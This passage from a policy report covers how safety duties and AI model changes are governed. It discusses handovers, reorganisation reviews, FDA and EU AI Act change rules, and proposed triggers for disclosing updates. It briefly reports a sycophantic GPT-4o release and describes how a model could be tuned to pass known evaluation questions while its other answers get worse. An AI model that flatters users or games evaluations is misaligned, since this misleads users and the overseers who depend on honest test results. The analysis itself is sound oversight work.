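| Help | Who can answer questions, and until when | Ana, until the end of April |
| Receiver's check | Summary in the receiver's own words, answers read, result of a test alert | Ben read 50 answers; the test alert reached him in four minutes |

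The engineer in the first example of a flawed handover would have learned about the raised threshold from the "exceptions" field. The "open problems" field is for oddities like the message board that one of OpenAI's teams saw in May 2026. "Blind spots" is the hardest field to fill in, because people can list only the gaps they know about. Anthropic's staff, for example, could not have listed the contractors' platforms while they believed the filters covered them. The receiver can find some of the missing gaps by sending a known dangerous request through every route into the system and checking that each one triggers an alert.

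Nobody has tested this record. People could easily neglect a form with twelve fields, just as experienced doctors filled in the hospital form only 45% of the time. Software can enter the versions, thresholds and access rights, so that people have to write only about problems, blind spots and plans.

### Reviewing a reorganisation before it happens

Chemical plants have long reviewed equipment changes before making them, and some review staffing changes the same way. After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that federal rules require a safety review before mergers, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts that could affect safety. Since 2017, California has required its refineries to assess certain changes, such as staffing cuts, in advance.

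A company that wanted to merge its AI safety and research teams could do this in four steps:

1. List every safety duty of the current staff, including informal ones such as reading strange answers on a Friday afternoon.
2. Write down who will take over each duty, how many hours it takes, and whether that person has the skill and the authority.
3. Act out a few difficult cases, such as a serious alert at 3 a.m. in the first week, and see where the alert goes.
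4. Delay the change until every duty has an owner, and check again a month later.

The second step would probably have raised doubts about BP's merger of two control-desk jobs at Texas City. A review helps only if managers act on it, though. BP's later reviews recommended a second operator, but managers did not fully adopt the recommendation.

The evidence for these reviews comes from engineering practice. Nobody seems to have compared accident rates after reorganisations with and without a review. The reviews also take time and require telling many people about a plan that leaders may want to keep secret. A sudden resignation leaves no time for a review, which is a good reason to name deputies in advance.

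### Rules on changing a model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes when they first apply for permission to sell a medical AI device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one, which reduces the delay to planned improvements. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

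Such plans suit yearly retraining on new scans better than urgent repair of an unforeseen fault. They are a regulatory practice, and these documents contain no evidence on whether devices with them fail less often.

The EU's AI Act works in a similar way for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must show that it meets the law's requirements, which is called a conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, explains that a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. The Act's *Recital 128* (European Commission) gives a change of operating system as an example. It exempts changes that result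 from a system continuing to learn after release, if the provider fixed and assessed them beforehand.

Whether an update counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on how the provider wrote its first assessment. CERRE describes a supplier that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer one, making the tool's predictions considerably more or less accurate. If the assessment had anticipated such updates, this might not count as a substantial modification. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. Broad descriptions make safety fixes quicker, but they also make a new assessment less likely when one would be useful. CERRE's project had support or comments from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the EU treats updates, though the author takes responsibility for the conclusions.

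Another of its examples shows why examining one system at a time can fail. A hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different supplier, to raise an alarm if they get worse afterwards. The alarm is more sensitive for patients whom the first program rates as high-risk. The first supplier then improves its program, within a plan it had declared in advance, and this slightly changes what the scores mean. The second program may now raise alarms for the wrong patients, although it has not changed. Neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The first supplier's update has put the second supplier's monitor out of date, which is another case of asynchronous evolution.

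Article 72 of the EU AI Act might help, because it requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after their release. Where relevant, they must also analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems (SpringLex, 2024). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the EU has since dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Providers still need a monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance by September 2027.

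Most of these duties do not apply yet. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Sources disagree about when the monitoring duties begin. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* says that monitoring and incident-reporting duties have applied to some of those products since 2 August 2026. But the EU also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duties probably have little effect until those rules apply.

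The regulation also largely exempts systems already on the market by the later dates, unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. For other systems, the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid large changes, including ones that would make an old system safer.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. The EU's code of practice for these developers is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must update a model's safety report when the report's conclusions may no longer hold. If the reason is a deliberate change they made to the model, they must finish the update before releasing the change.

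California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but generally gives developers 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to report a serious safety incident.

### Rules on changing the people

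These rules mostly take effect when a product changes. They deal with changes of staff only indirectly.

| Rule | What happens when staff or teams change |
|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Nothing; the plans cover changes to the device |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Organisations that use a system must keep giving oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Signatories must keep responsibilities for risk clearly assigned, with enough resources |
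| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish and explain any major change to its safety framework within 30 days, which a reorganisation may require |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California |

The EU code probably comes closest to covering the reorganisation of a safety team, because signatories have to say who oversees and monitors serious risks. A company that dissolved the team doing this work would have to assign the work to somebody else. But none of these rules appears to require a written handover, a period of overlap or a risk review before a reorganisation, so a company could formally comply the same day by naming someone new for each duty.

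CERRE suggests that EU guidance on risky changes could also cover organisational ones, such as a shift in responsibility for monitoring or a transfer of control from the provider to its customer. A provider could then not assume that a system was unchanged just because its software had stayed the same, though not every resignation would count as a substantial modification.

### Requiring disclosure when behaviour changes

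Laws often use phrases such as "material change" without specifying how large a change has to be to qualify. In *Silent Updates*, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall propose three triggers that developers and regulators could measure more easily.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores, a clear change in which requests the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model's safety again in full |
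| Drift | Measurable changes in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, available tools or other parts around the model | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

The component trigger is easy to apply, and it covers changes that rules about models tend to miss. It would have applied to Anthropic's instruction to Claude to write less and to the edits that preceded Grok's offensive posts. Relabeling a launch as a "flag flip" also becomes less useful, because a change to routing or filtering counts whatever it is called.

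The capability trigger might have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy. The drift trigger might have shown that the answers had changed, but not whether they had become more dangerous. None of the triggers, including the component trigger, would have revealed Anthropic's eleven-month gap in monitoring contractors, because that safeguard was incomplete from the start.

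Choosing the thresholds is difficult, and the paper offers its numbers only as illustrations. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of test questions, and testers ask 1,000 new questions after each update. Even if the true rate stays the same, the measured rate will rise by half a percentage point or more over 20% of the time, so a half-point threshold would trigger many needless evaluations. A two-point threshold would almost never give a false alarm, but it would miss a real doubling of the rate about half the time. Testers can reduce both errors by asking more questions, at greater cost.

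A company that knows which questions trigger a full evaluation could also train its model to do well on them while the model's other answers get worse. A team could do this unintentionally by correcting every answer that fails the test. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge the problem and suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

These remedies help only partly, as the proposal acknowledges. Secret questions reach the developer's servers as soon as a tester uses them. Changing the questions makes results harder to compare, because a higher failure rate may just mean harder questions. Testers can avoid this problem by asking the old and new versions the same new questions, but only if the developer keeps the old snapshot available. They also need permission, because most of the developers' terms could forbid benchmarking. The proposal therefore includes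 legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

The proposed triggers have not been tested in practice. Developers would have to pay for more tests and audits, and a full evaluation could delay a safety fix unless the rules let developers release urgent fixes before evaluating them. *Silent Updates* compares the idea with aviation and medicine, where companies already have to disclose certain changes and have them reassessed. It does not include a trigger for changes in who monitors a system. A regulator could add one by requiring developers to report confidentially when a monitoring duty changes hands and who has accepted it.
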